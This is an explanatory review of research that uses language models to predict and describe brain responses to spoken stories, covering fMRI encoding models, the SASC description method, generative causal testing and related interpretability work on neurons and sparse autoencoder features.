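# Explaining brain responses to language by querying language models: the work of Alexander Huth, Chandan Singh and colleagues

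## Predicting brain responses to language, and why good predictions do not explain them

Areas of the human cerebral cortex differ in the kind of language they respond to. Some respond most strongly when a story describes places, others when it describes people and their interactions. Neuroscientists call this an area's selectivity. Since 2023, the neuroscientist Alexander Huth, Chandan Singh of Microsoft Research and their colleagues have used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind modern chatbots, to describe selectivity in words and test whether those descriptions are correct.

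Huth, who worked at the University of Texas at Austin and later moved to Berkeley, is best known for mapping where the cortex represents the meanings of words. Singh builds methods for making machine-learning models understandable to people. Richard Antonello, Shailee Jain and Huth developed many of the predictive models that the later work builds on, and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research co-authored much of that later work. Together they produced SASC, which writes a short description of what a part of the brain responds to; generative causal testing, which checks such descriptions in new brain scans; and QA-Emb, which predicts brain activity from an LLM's answers to yes/no questions about a text. All three methods start from an older tool, the encoding model.

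### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that lag the activity by a few seconds and blur it in time. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, about 2.6 mm on a side in most of these studies, and records one number per voxel every two seconds. A storyteller says about six words in that time, so each measurement reflects several words.

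The data are fMRI recordings of people listening to podcasts. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes eight participants who each heard 27 unscripted autobiographical stories from *The Moth*. Three of them returned for ten more sessions, and nearly all the fMRI results in this line of work come from those three. Later papers usually give the total as 20 hours per person. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) reports roughly 95 stories and 33,000 time points, while the release that LeBel and colleagues describe has 949 minutes, just under 16 hours. Each participant's cortex is divided into roughly 90,000 to 100,000 voxels.

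The three listeners are atypical. Of the eight, they had the most repeatable brain responses when the same story played again, and encoding models predicted those responses best. Their scores show what the method can do with very good data.

### Building an encoding model

An encoding model predicts the response of a voxel from features of what the person hears. To build these features, someone first transcribes the story, software aligns the text with the audio, and a person corrects the alignment by hand, so that every word has a time. An embedding then turns each word into a list of numbers. With the 985-number embedding that Huth's group long used, a three-word phrase becomes a table of three rows and 985 columns. Because words arrive faster than brain images, a smoothing filter resamples the table to one row every two seconds.

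The model must also account for the lag of the blood response, which varies across the brain. The researchers give it four copies of the features, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, and fit separate weights for each copy rather than assuming a fixed lag. A 985-feature embedding therefore needs 3,940 weights for every voxel.

Ridge regression finds the weights. For voxel $v$ it solves

$$\hat{\beta}_v = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{t} \left( y_v(t) - x(t)^{\top}\beta \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

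where $y_v(t)$ is the recorded response at time $t$, $x(t)$ is the list of delayed features at that time, and $\beta$ is the list of weights. The first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large weights. Without the second, a regression on thousands of overlapping features would fit the noise in the training stories. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance, and researchers choose it by repeatedly holding back part of the training data to see which value predicts best. Each voxel gets its own fit, so one listener yields some 100,000 separate models that share the same features.

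Finally, researchers test the model on a story that was not used to fit it. The model predicts each voxel's response over the length of the story, and the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses is the test correlation, $r$.

### Reading the scores

Squaring $r$ gives the share of a voxel's variance that the prediction accounts for, so a test correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1%. Papers in this field often report averages near 0.1 over the whole cortex, even when the model predicts some voxels well. LeBel and colleagues point out that most voxels in the cortex are not selective for meaning, which lowers the average. If one voxel in ten reaches 0.55 and the other nine sit at 0.05, the mean is 0.10, but the model accounts for 30% of the variance in the best-predicted voxels. Real maps are similarly lopsided. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and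 scientific theories* (2024) reports many voxels above 0.7, and the best voxels in one listener studied by Antonello and colleagues reached 0.82, or two thirds of the variance.

Noise lowers the scores too. Even a perfect model could not predict the random part of a recording, and the highest correlation it could reach, the noise ceiling, is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{noise power}}{\text{signal power}}}}$$

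where $N$ is the number of times the listener heard the test story. If noise is ten times as strong as signal, one hearing caps the correlation at 0.30, and the average of ten hearings raises the cap to 0.71. For this reason the three listeners heard two test stories five times each and another ten times, and the researchers averaged the responses. Measured against the ceiling, the model that Antonello and colleagues examined was close to the best possible in the precuneus, on the inner face of the parietal lobe, and in higher auditory cortex. In the angular gyrus, which neuroscientists usually associate with high-level meaning, it still had a good way to go.

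Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the listener and on small choices in the analysis. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the same 985-feature embedding on all three listeners and got average scores of 0.077, 0.096 and 0.117. That spread is wider than most of the gaps between methods. Antonello and colleagues noticed that a language model fed a long stretch of text carries implicit information about how recently the story began. The signal in some voxels drifts slowly during the first minute or so of a scan, and an encoding model can use this information to predict the drift, which inflates its score by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory cortex. They now exclude the first 100 seconds of each test story from scoring.

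### From readable features to hidden states

The 985-number embedding, known as Eng1000, comes from *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, by Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016). They counted how often each word in a large collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments occurred within 15 words of each of 985 common English words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother". A word's embedding is its 985 counts, after some rescaling. Words on related subjects occur near similar words, so the embeddings for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, while those for "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22.

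When fitted to the brain responses of seven people who had listened to about two hours of stories, the embedding predicted responses across large parts of both hemispheres. The main division was between voxels that responded more strongly to social and emotional words and voxels that responded more strongly to words for touch, place, number and sight. The layout was similar across people. Readers can see where such a result comes from because every weight in the model belongs to a known English word.

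Eng1000 ignores context, so "left" gets the same 985 numbers in "turn left" as in "she left him". In 2018, Jain and Huth addressed this in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI* by using a small language model, a network they had trained on Reddit comments to predict the next word. They replaced Eng1000's word counts with the network's hidden state, a running internal summary that it updates as it processes a sentence. The hidden state also had 985 numbers, so both sets of features required the same number of weights to fit. The new features predicted responses better in nearly every brain area, and their predictions improved as the network received more preceding words, up to about 10 or 15. When Jain and Huth gave the network random words as context, most of the gain disappeared.

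Antonello and colleagues found that larger models improved predictions further, with test correlation rising by about 15% across one family of language models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Beyond 30 billion the gains stopped, probably because the hidden states had grown so wide that, with four delays, each voxel had more weights to fit than time points. More scanning helped far more than larger models did, and ten times as many training stories more than doubled the correlation.

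The same growth made the models impossible to interpret. A hidden state in the 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 numbers, none with a labeled meaning, and including delays brings the total to 28,672 weights per voxel. The model can predict how a voxel will respond to a new sentence, but nobody can tell from the weights what the voxel responds to. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), Huth and his co-authors ask whether a model as inscrutable as the brain advances science, or whether understanding requires a theory that people can put into words. They do not argue the point at length, but their methods favor theories in words.

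### Useful features or a predicting brain?

We might learn something from an unreadable model by asking why it works. A popular explanation draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what is coming and learns from its errors. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and models that predict words better also tend to predict brain responses better. Some researchers have concluded from this that the brain predicts words too.

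Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, think the conclusion does not follow. They gathered 97 ways of representing the same text as numbers, taken from word embeddings, grammatical taggers, and the layers of several language models and translation systems. For each representation, they measured how well it predicted the brain responses of five listeners and how well it predicted the next word. The two scores correlated at 0.847, in line with the earlier findings. They then reduced every representation to 20 numbers, so that longer ones would have no advantage, and measured what they call generality, which is how well one representation can be used to reconstruct the other 96. Generality correlated with brain prediction at 0.864, which was not statistically different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

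As a deliberately absurd comparison, Antonello and Huth also measured how well each representation could reproduce the internal states of an English-to-German translation system. This had a correlation of 0.780 with how well the representation predicted brain responses, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. If the first correlation were evidence that the brain predicts words, this one would be evidence that it translates into German. They think the better explanation is that next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover features of language that are useful for almost any task, and that brain responses depend on many of the same features.

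Their other argument compares the layers of a single model. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with twelve layers, the last layers are best at predicting the next word, but the ninth predicts brain responses best. An average over brain areas could hide a few that do hold predictions, so they fitted three models of the brain responses, using the ninth layer, the twelfth, and both. Adding the twelfth layer explained nothing significant beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex. This is weaker evidence than the German comparison because it depends on the assumption that a predicting brain would predict individual words. A defender of predictive coding can reply that the brain predicts at the level of concepts. Antonello and Huth find that reply plausible but too vague to test, and they state that none of their results count against predictive coding itself.

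Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) defend the opposing view in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*. They analyzed scans of 304 listeners and argue that the brain predicts over several timescales at once. Part of the evidence for prediction is that information about upcoming words improves the fit to present brain activity. But neighboring words carry information about each other ("Statue of" makes the next word easy to guess), so the fit could improve even if the brain were not predicting anything.

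In 2026 Schönmann, Szewczyk, de Lange and Heilbron tested this worry on a closely related finding, that brain activity seems to carry information about a word before the person hears it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes their approach. They replaced the brain in the analysis with two systems that cannot predict anything: an embedding that represents only the current word, and a record of the sound. Both also seemed to carry information about a word before it was heard, and a standard correction for links between neighboring words did not remove the effect. Antonello, who is a party to this dispute, concludes that encoding models are correlational and that claims about mechanism need experiments that intervene.

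### How far a good score can be trusted

When an encoding model successfully predicts activity in a part of the brain, the modest interpretation is that some of the information in the model's features is also present there (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Antonello, Vaidya and Huth made the stronger claim in 2023 that a model which predicts well across new stimuli must use representations similar to the brain's. The German comparison is a reason to prefer the modest interpretation.

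In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) doubts even some of the modest claims. Brain signals and text features both change slowly, and two slow signals can correlate by chance. Jia therefore required language-model features to outperform decoys, such as the same features shifted in time or random numbers with the same smoothness, and to pass several further tests. None of the 146 comparisons met all these requirements, although the procedure did detect a signal that Jia had planted.

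That result does not transfer easily to Huth's data. Jia's main datasets are recordings from electrodes and magnetic sensors, not fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw correlation, so most of the models predicted badly even before a decoy was introduced, far below a correlation of 0.7 for a voxel on a new story. LeBel and colleagues also have a partial safeguard, because their significance test shuffles the recorded response in blocks of ten time points, which keeps much of its slow drift but breaks its link to the story. Jia does not claim that the result applies to language models and brains in general.

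*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses a sparse autoencoder to re-express a language model's hidden states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and adds a measure of how surprising each word is. The model's primary, general features predicted brain responses, and its idiosyncratic features did not account for the fit. This makes it less likely that the predictions succeed because a voxel happens to match an unusual feature among the model's many. It is also consistent with Antonello and Huth's account, in which general features produce the good predictions.

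## Describing a text module in words: SASC, 2023

An encoding model may have tens of thousands of hard-to-interpret weights for each voxel, but anyone can feed it text and record the output. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) based a method on this in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. They call any function that takes text and returns one number a text module. The fitted model of a voxel and a unit inside a language model are both text modules, so one procedure can describe either. Their procedure, SASC (Summarize and Score), treats the module as a black box. It produces a short description of the text that gives the module's highest output and a score for how far to trust that description.

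### From phrases to a scored description

A program first extracts every distinct three-word phrase from a corpus. The podcast transcripts contain about 140,000 of them. The program runs each phrase through the module, ranks the phrases by the module's response, and picks 30 at random from the top 50, so that the result does not depend only on the few strongest. An LLM then reads the 30 phrases and proposes a common theme, five times. In 2023 the LLM was GPT-3, which later models have since surpassed.

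An LLM will find a theme in almost any list, so each candidate description then has to pass a test on new text. The LLM writes ten short texts that fit the description and ten that do not, and the program runs all twenty through the module. The explanation score is

$$\text{explanation score} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\right] \quad \text{in units of } \sigma_f$$

where $f$ is the module, $\text{Text}^+$ is the related text, $\text{Text}^-$ is the unrelated text, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses across the corpus.

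Suppose a module's responses have a standard deviation of 0.4, and two of the candidate explanations are "food preparation" and "kitchens". Sentences about food preparation get an average response of 0.7 and unrelated sentences get 0.1, so the score for "food preparation" is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 1.5. Sentences about kitchens average 0.5, so the score for "kitchens" is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 1.0. SASC keeps "food preparation" and reports it with its score of 1.5.

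SASC's design limits what it can describe. It describes only the strongest responses, so it misses whatever suppresses a module. It uses three-word phrases, so it cannot detect patterns that depend on long context or on position in a sentence. It is unlikely to produce a description about mathematics if the corpus contains none, and no single theme can describe a module that responds to several unrelated things.

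### Modules with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a voxel, so Singh and colleagues first tried SASC on 54 artificial modules whose descriptions they had chosen. Each module has a target phrase, such as "physics" or "sarcasm", and returns the negative distance between the embeddings of that phrase and the input text. It therefore responds most to text close to the phrase in meaning. They also ran SASC without its scoring step to see what that step contributes.

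| Setting | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most in the noisy setting, where the noise was three times as large as the module's normal variation. But the researchers added noise only while ranking phrases and used clean responses for scoring, so the 22-point gain probably overstates how much scoring helps. Descriptions with higher scores were also correct more often, which is a more useful result for later work and the main reason to treat the score as a measure of confidence.

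The researchers checked the answers by hand, using a fairly generous standard. One dataset contains texts that support Hillary Clinton and another contains texts that oppose her, but the modules for both have the target phrase "Hillary", so a description could pass without distinguishing support from opposition. In a stricter automatic check, 81.5% of the descriptions were closer to their own target than to any other. These modules may also be easier to describe than voxels, because each one is built to detect a short phrase.

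### BERT's transformer factors

The next test used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as 768 numbers at each of 13 layers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so Singh and colleagues used units that other researchers had extracted by dictionary learning.

Dictionary learning starts from the idea that each list of 768 numbers is a sum of a few patterns from a much larger stock. In its usual form it looks for patterns $d_j$ and coefficients $a_j$ that minimize

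$$\sum_{x} \Big( \big\lVert x - \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j(x)| \Big)$$

where $x$ runs over the lists that BERT computes for a large body of text. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few patterns are active for any given word. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had found 1,500 such patterns in BERT in 2021, called them transformer factors, and described some of them by hand. A factor's coefficient, computed from the average of BERT's numbers over a text, is a single number, which makes the factor a text module.

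SASC's descriptions could be compared with human ones for 31 factors. SASC scored higher on 19 of them, or 61%, and its mean score was 1.6, against 1.0 for the human descriptions. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two can be of similar quality, and the full list of scores doesn't support a stronger claim. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 12 about 28% of the time. SASC's mean is higher because of two factors, on which it scored 11.19 and 9.83. On the remaining 29, its mean is 0.99, below the human mean of 1.11. SASC still has the higher median, 0.47 to 0.19, but both are low.

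The comparison also favored SASC because it chooses its description by the same score that is later used to judge it. Each score rests on only ten related and ten unrelated texts, so chance affects it. If the module's responses vary as much across these texts as across the corpus, and all five candidates are equally good, the best of the five will score about half a standard deviation too high by chance. Each human description was scored once, with no such selection. The human descriptions may also have scored lower because of how the LLM wrote the test sentences. "Past tense" scored −0.77 and "Close Parentheses" −0.08, perhaps because an LLM asked to write phrases similar to the concept of the past tense may write about grammar instead of using the past tense.

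SASC then described all 1,500 factors at every layer. The average score was 1.77, and scores fell toward the deeper layers. To test whether the descriptions were useful, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the factors and read the descriptions of the 25 that carried the most weight. For sorting news headlines by subject, 96% of the descriptions were relevant, such as "professional sports teams" for sports, compared with only 35% for recognizing emotions in tweets. In one run of the emotion task, the most heavily weighted factor was described as "types of road interchanges". An auditor would want to know whether that description is wrong or the classifier was relying on something odd.

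### Descriptions of 1,500 voxels

To apply SASC to the brain, Singh and colleagues used encoding models built on the hidden states of LLaMA, a 30-billion-parameter language model from Meta. From each of the three podcast listeners, they chose 500 voxels that the models predicted well (the mean test correlation was 0.35) and that differed as much as possible in what they responded to.

Many of the descriptions are specific. One voxel's model responded most to phrases like "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and SASC described it as "food preparation". Other descriptions were "physical injury or pain", "counting or measuring time" and "relationships and loss". A few fit what neuroscientists already knew about the brain area containing the voxel. "Looking or staring in some way" came from a frontal area that responds to faces, and "laughter or amusement" came from auditory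 cortex, which responds to the sound of laughter. Descriptions about people, relationships and physical action were far more common for the voxels than for the BERT factors. The mean explanation score was 1.27.

That score measures the encoding model's response, and no listener heard the generated sentences. A model with a test correlation of 0.35 explains about 12% of a voxel's variance. It was also trained on continuous stories, but SASC applies it to three-word fragments. The model may respond strongly to phrases that would not activate the voxel, and SASC's description would then be accurate for the model but wrong for the brain.

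Singh and colleagues made one rough check of the descriptions against the recordings. They measured how close each description was in meaning to the words the listener had heard between two and eight seconds earlier, and correlated this with the voxel's recorded response. The average rank correlation was 0.033. Across 1,500 voxels, that is clearly above zero, but it is less than a tenth of what the encoding models achieved on the same voxels. They note that the three test stories may contain very few phrases that match a given description, and that published correlations in this field often lie between 0.01 and 0.1. The second point is weak because those figures usually average over large parts of the brain, whereas these voxels were among the best predicted. The descriptions were still hypotheses, and the obvious next step was to play matching text to people in a scanner.

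### The same idea at OpenAI

Singh and colleagues were motivated by AI safety as well as neuroscience. They cite safety and alignment among the reasons to worry about opaque language models, and suggest that trustworthy descriptions could help people audit powerful models for undesired behavior. OpenAI published a similar method at about the same time, for much the same reason. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. OpenAI hoped that such work would eventually reveal whether a model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, and presented it as a step toward automating alignment research.

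The two methods differ in how they score a description. In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of an existing text, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions that GPT-4's scoring had rated most confidently. It also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that they played the causal role in the model that the descriptions implied.

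The scores are probably poor partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of content. Much of the later work therefore describes the features of sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that perform dictionary learning. An encoder computes the feature activations from a hidden state, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them. Sparse autoencoders work for large models because a trained encoder needs only one pass per input, while classical dictionary learning solves a new optimization problem each time. Each feature can serve as a text module, and the website Neuronpedia stores LLM-written descriptions of these features.

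### What a score is worth

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that simulation has become the standard way to check a description, with tests on newly generated text as a complement. Both have known biases. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in two ways. They took the correct labels for a unit and either randomly deleted half of them, to mimic a description that is too narrow, or added as many wrong ones, to mimic one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

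Oikarinen and colleagues class the SASC score as a close relative of the mean activation difference, the average response to text that fits a description minus the average response to text that does not. Removing half the labels lowered this difference for only about 60% of units. Suppose a module responds equally to all pets. It will respond as strongly to sentences about dogs as to sentences about pets in general, so "dogs" and "pets" get the same score, even though only "pets" is correct. Similarly, if "food preparation" is right for a voxel's model, "slicing vegetables" might have scored just as well. Oikarinen and colleagues think any test based only on generated text has this problem, because the generated examples never cover everything the module responds to.

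OpenAI's version has the opposite problem. It computes the correlation on a mix of random texts and the texts that excite a neuron most, and this correlation often did not fall when a description became too broad. Plain correlation over randomly sampled text passed both checks, and it also best distinguished correct descriptions from incorrect ones for units with a known function.

Some scores can be high even when the scorer ignores the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test called fuzzing, which marks some words in a passage and asks an LLM whether they fit the description. In the tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model, most of the positive passages have the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle word is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, while the LLMs that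 read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counts them was nearly as accurate. The descriptions still contain information, because on passages without these cues, a commercial scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's.

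The same control would suit SASC. If a voxel's model responds to any vivid sentence, almost any vivid description will score well. Testing the model on sentences written for a different voxel would reveal this. Singh and colleagues made that comparison for their artificial modules, which responded selectively, but did not report it for the voxels.

Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random choice of examples, the LLM that writes the descriptions and the wording. Together these affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. In one of their two models, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the ten best-described features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as often as expected by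 chance. Average scores were stable. SASC also depends on random draws, so its mean of 1.27 over 1,500 voxels is much more reliable than the score of any one voxel.

### Agents that revise their descriptions

SASC writes its candidates once and picks one. More recent systems use an LLM agent that tests a description, looks at where it fails and rewrites it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes twelve examples and twelve close counterexamples for each description. In one case, it corrected a label about technology and troubleshooting after finding that the feature actually responded to informal French. A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the LLM. The French example is better evidence than these win rates, because with up to four revisions competing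 against one original, a revision would win up to 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The agent can also report that two different descriptions fit equally well, which SASC cannot do.

Other agents try to explain circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent's explanations with published ones and found the agent about as good as a single LLM call that received all the data. But they came to distrust the comparison, because the LLM had memorized at least one of the published explanations and some of the others were questionable. For example, researchers had labeled one component as attending to the previous word, but it gave that word the most attention in only 42% of new examples.

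Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using cases where the answer is known, as SASC did with its artificial modules. Their 84 circuits come from small programs, so the role of each part is documented. The best agents identified the type of component 79% of the time and the overall task 83% of the time. The stronger LLMs usually proposed sensible hypotheses, but more often went wrong when designing and running the tests.

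### Sparse features in the brain

Sparse autoencoders also let researchers build a voxel model from features that already have descriptions. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute used brain recordings from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. They passed the sentences through a small Google model, Gemma 2, and an autoencoder with about 32,000 features. For each voxel, one regression selected a small set of features and another fitted their weights. About 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the full hidden states.

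An earlier analysis had found two main dimensions in the responses, how hard a sentence is to process and how abstract it is, but some voxels responded reliably and followed neither. Among 160 of these, the researchers found 32 that shared a set of features for relationships, emotions, pronouns and people doing things. They then looked for the same profile in 1,490 further voxels without using their locations. In five of the eight people, 80% of the matching voxels and 23% of the other well-predicted voxels lay in the left temporoparietal junction, an area that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds. The other three people did not clearly show the pattern, and nobody had mapped the area separately in these participants.

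People still describe each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which can mislead them. One of the two features that the voxel models selected most often simply responds to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of any text. Its average over a sentence is therefore higher when the sentence has fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this average indirectly measured how many rare words the language model had split into pieces. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute worked this out from how they had averaged the activations. SASC would probably have missed it because it looks for a common theme in short phrases.

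## Testing the descriptions in the scanner: generative causal testing

SASC's descriptions of voxels were, at best, accurate descriptions of an encoding model. To test whether they also hold for the brain, Antonello, Singh, Huth and their colleagues had an LLM write stories from such descriptions, then scanned the three podcast listeners again while they read the stories. They call this method generative causal testing (GCT). *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* first appeared in October 2024, and the team has since revised it. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026).

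### Writing a story for 17 voxels

The team again used SASC to describe 500 well-predicted voxels per person, this time with GPT-4 and phrases of one to three words. They kept the 40 voxels per person with the highest stability score, which measures how well two encoding models of the same voxel agree. They then picked 17 of these by hand so that the descriptions would vary. Because these voxels were among the most stable, a typical voxel would probably do worse.

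GPT-4 wrote each story one paragraph at a time. The first prompt asked for the opening of a long, coherent story about one description, such as food preparation. Each later prompt asked for a paragraph that continued the story but turned to another description. The prompts also included some of the phrases for which the voxel's encoding model predicted the strongest responses. The team calls the results driving paragraphs because each one should increase the response of a particular voxel. They generated eight stories per person and kept the best six for the pilot participant, S02, and the best two for each of S01 and S03. Participants read the stories on a screen, with the words appearing at about the pace of speech. Since the encoding models were built from responses recorded while people listened, a description that passes this test is unlikely to reflect only how certain words sound.

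For each voxel $v$, the driving score is

$$d_v = \bar{y}_{v,v} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq v} \bar{y}_{v,j}$$

where $\bar{y}_{v,j}$ is the voxel's average response during the paragraph written for voxel $j$, and $n$ is the number of paragraphs, here 17. In words, it is the response to the voxel's own paragraph minus the average response to the other 16, in standard deviations. Related descriptions make the test harder to pass. In S02, for example, a voxel described as responding to locations also responded to the paragraph about directions, which raised the average that its own paragraph had to beat.

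### How strongly the voxels responded

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, and the mean driving score was 0.198. A permutation test, which compares a voxel's response to its own paragraph with its responses to randomly chosen other paragraphs, gave *p* = 0.020 for S01, *p* < 0.00001 for S02 and *p* = 0.009 for S03. S02 had three times as many stories as the others. S01's head moved an average of 0.27 mm between images, compared with about 0.1 mm for the other two.

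The count of 41 somewhat overstates how many descriptions worked, because a voxel with a wrong description still has an even chance of a positive score. If ten voxels with wrong descriptions scored below zero, about ten more probably scored above it by luck. That would mean around 30 of the 51 descriptions worked.

To judge the size of the effect, the team estimated the highest driving scores they could have expected in S02. They took the score that the encoding model predicted for each voxel, capped the model's most extreme predictions, and scaled the result down to allow for the model's errors. Depending on the cap, the estimated maximum averaged between 0.53 and 0.83. The actual average in S02 was 0.26, about a third to a half of the estimated maximum. Scores were highest for "measurements" (0.79) and "food preparation" (0.60), and slightly negative for "surprise", "emotion" and "hair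 and clothing".

This ceiling favors the method because the team measured the encoding model's accuracy on the new stories themselves. A voxel with a poor encoding model therefore gets a low ceiling, so a low score for that voxel counts less against the method. The estimates for single voxels are also rough. For example, the voxel described as responding to "birthdays" scored 0.26, above its ceiling of 0.21.

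Another difficulty is that the prompts contained phrases that had produced the encoding model's strongest responses, so a paragraph might succeed because of those phrases even if the description was poor. Responses did peak about six seconds after such phrases appeared, which is the normal lag of the blood response. But the same paragraphs also raised the responses of other voxels with the same description, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.19 for the target voxels. The prompts did not include those other voxels' phrases, so most of the effect seems to come from the description, although voxels that share a description probably share some phrases too.

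### Why stability predicts success

A driving paragraph can fail because it doesn't match the description, because the encoding model doesn't predict a strong response to it, or because the model's prediction is wrong. The team used an LLM to rate how well each paragraph matched its description, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the driving scores (−0.05). The encoding models also predicted strong responses to most paragraphs. The team therefore attributes most failures to wrong predictions by the encoding models. A model can accurately predict responses to the test stories and still be wrong about content that rarely comes up in podcasts.

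The stability score is meant to identify such models in advance. For each voxel, the team fitted two encoding models to the same recordings, one using hidden states from LLaMA and the other using hidden states from OPT, an older language model from Meta. They ran every distinct phrase from the podcasts through both and correlated the predicted responses. In all three people, voxels with higher stability scores responded more strongly to the paragraphs written for those voxels.

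The two LLMs represent text differently, so when the encoding models agree about which phrases excite a voxel, the agreement probably comes from the brain recordings and not from a quirk of one LLM. Both encoding models could still make the same error, because they were trained on the same scans of people listening to the same podcasts. If the storytellers mostly mentioned food while describing family gatherings, for example, both models could predict that a voxel responds to food when it actually responds to family.

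### Known regions, and three that respond to places

The team next applied GCT to eight regions of interest (ROIs), brain areas already marked out in separate scans. In S02, all eight responded significantly more to the paragraphs written for them. Some descriptions matched what neuroscientists already believed, such as "body parts" for the extrastriate body area, but others did not, such as "personal growth and reflection" for the occipital face area, which is named for its response to faces.

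Three of the eight regions respond to places: the occipital place area (OPA), the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC). Paragraphs written for any one of them also raised the responses of the other two. To separate them, the team looked for descriptions that should raise one region's response while suppressing the others, and told the LLM what to leave out. The new OPA paragraphs, for instance, could describe directions but not name a city or country. Place names and directions usually occur together in ordinary speech, so their effects would be hard to separate using recordings of podcasts alone.

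In S02, this worked for two of the three regions. "Location names" selectively raised the response of the RSC and "unappetizing foods" selectively raised that of the PPA, but "spatial positioning and directions" raised the responses of all three. In S03, the team separated all three regions. Microsoft Research reports that GCT "teased the three apart", but this is true only of S03. The PPA's original description was "scenes and settings". "Unappetizing foods" is only the content that best distinguished it from its two neighbors, and similar descriptions should be read the same way.

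Because the scanner records the whole brain, each driving paragraph also gives a map of where the cortex responds to its topic. In S02, the paragraphs about food preparation activated an area near the fusiform face area where earlier studies had found responses to pictures of food. The team also compared these maps with an Eng1000 model's weights for matching words, such as "cook" for food preparation. The average correlation was 0.25 in S02 and 0.09 in S03, where it was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues later used such maps to check an encoding model built from yes/no questions.

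### Searching the prefrontal cortex

Prefrontal cortex may contain many small specialized areas, which studies that average over people can easily miss. The team divided it into small circular patches, 582 in S02 and 535 in S03, and described each one. They kept the patches with a stability score of at least 0.6, which left 73 in S02 and 128 in S03. They grouped the descriptions into four topics and scanned both people reading new stories about those topics. S01 could not return for this experiment.

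In S02, 47 of the 73 patches (64%) responded significantly, but in S03 only 21 of 128 (16%) did. The responsive patches were in similar places in the two people. Patches near the top of the inner frontal lobe responded to phrases about one person noticing or recognizing another, such as "the guard spotted us". Others, close to the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area, responded to words that signal dialogue, such as "said" and "told". The other two topics were clock times and measurements such as "fifty feet".

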